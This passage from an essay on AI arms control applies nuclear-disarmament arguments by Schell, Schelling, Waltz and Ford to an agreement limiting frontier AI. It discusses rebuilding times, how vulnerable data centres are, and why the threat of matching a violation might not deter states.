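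Preparation takes few resources, so both sides would probably try to shorten their T. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, another critic Ford discusses, expected countries that had dismantled their nuclear arsenals to worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rebuild. For AI, the result could be equal but very short rebuilding times, with teams rehearsing and keeping their code up to date. The two sides would then have the balance Schell wanted, but they would also be as nervous as Schelling feared. An agreement could try to avoid this by setting the same level of readiness for everyone and letting inspectors check it, though it is much harder to check whether a team has rehearsed than to inspect a factory.

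Schell's requirement that the means of rebuilding survive an attack is also hard to meet. The largest data centres are visible from space and need hundreds of megawatts of power, so an enemy could disable them without nuclear weapons. The United States could lose several large sites and still have enough chips to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. China has fewer large sites and would have to rely more on connecting small ones.

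Ford adds an objection that applies even if every country could rebuild equally fast and every data centre were safe. The threat of matching a violation deters a country only if it wants an advantage over those who could match it. A country that feared a neighbour's stronger army might want nuclear weapons even if its rivals rearmed too. Likewise, companies and governments also want AI for profit, science and defence against other threats, and a country that left an agreement for those reasons might not mind if others rebuilt their models too.
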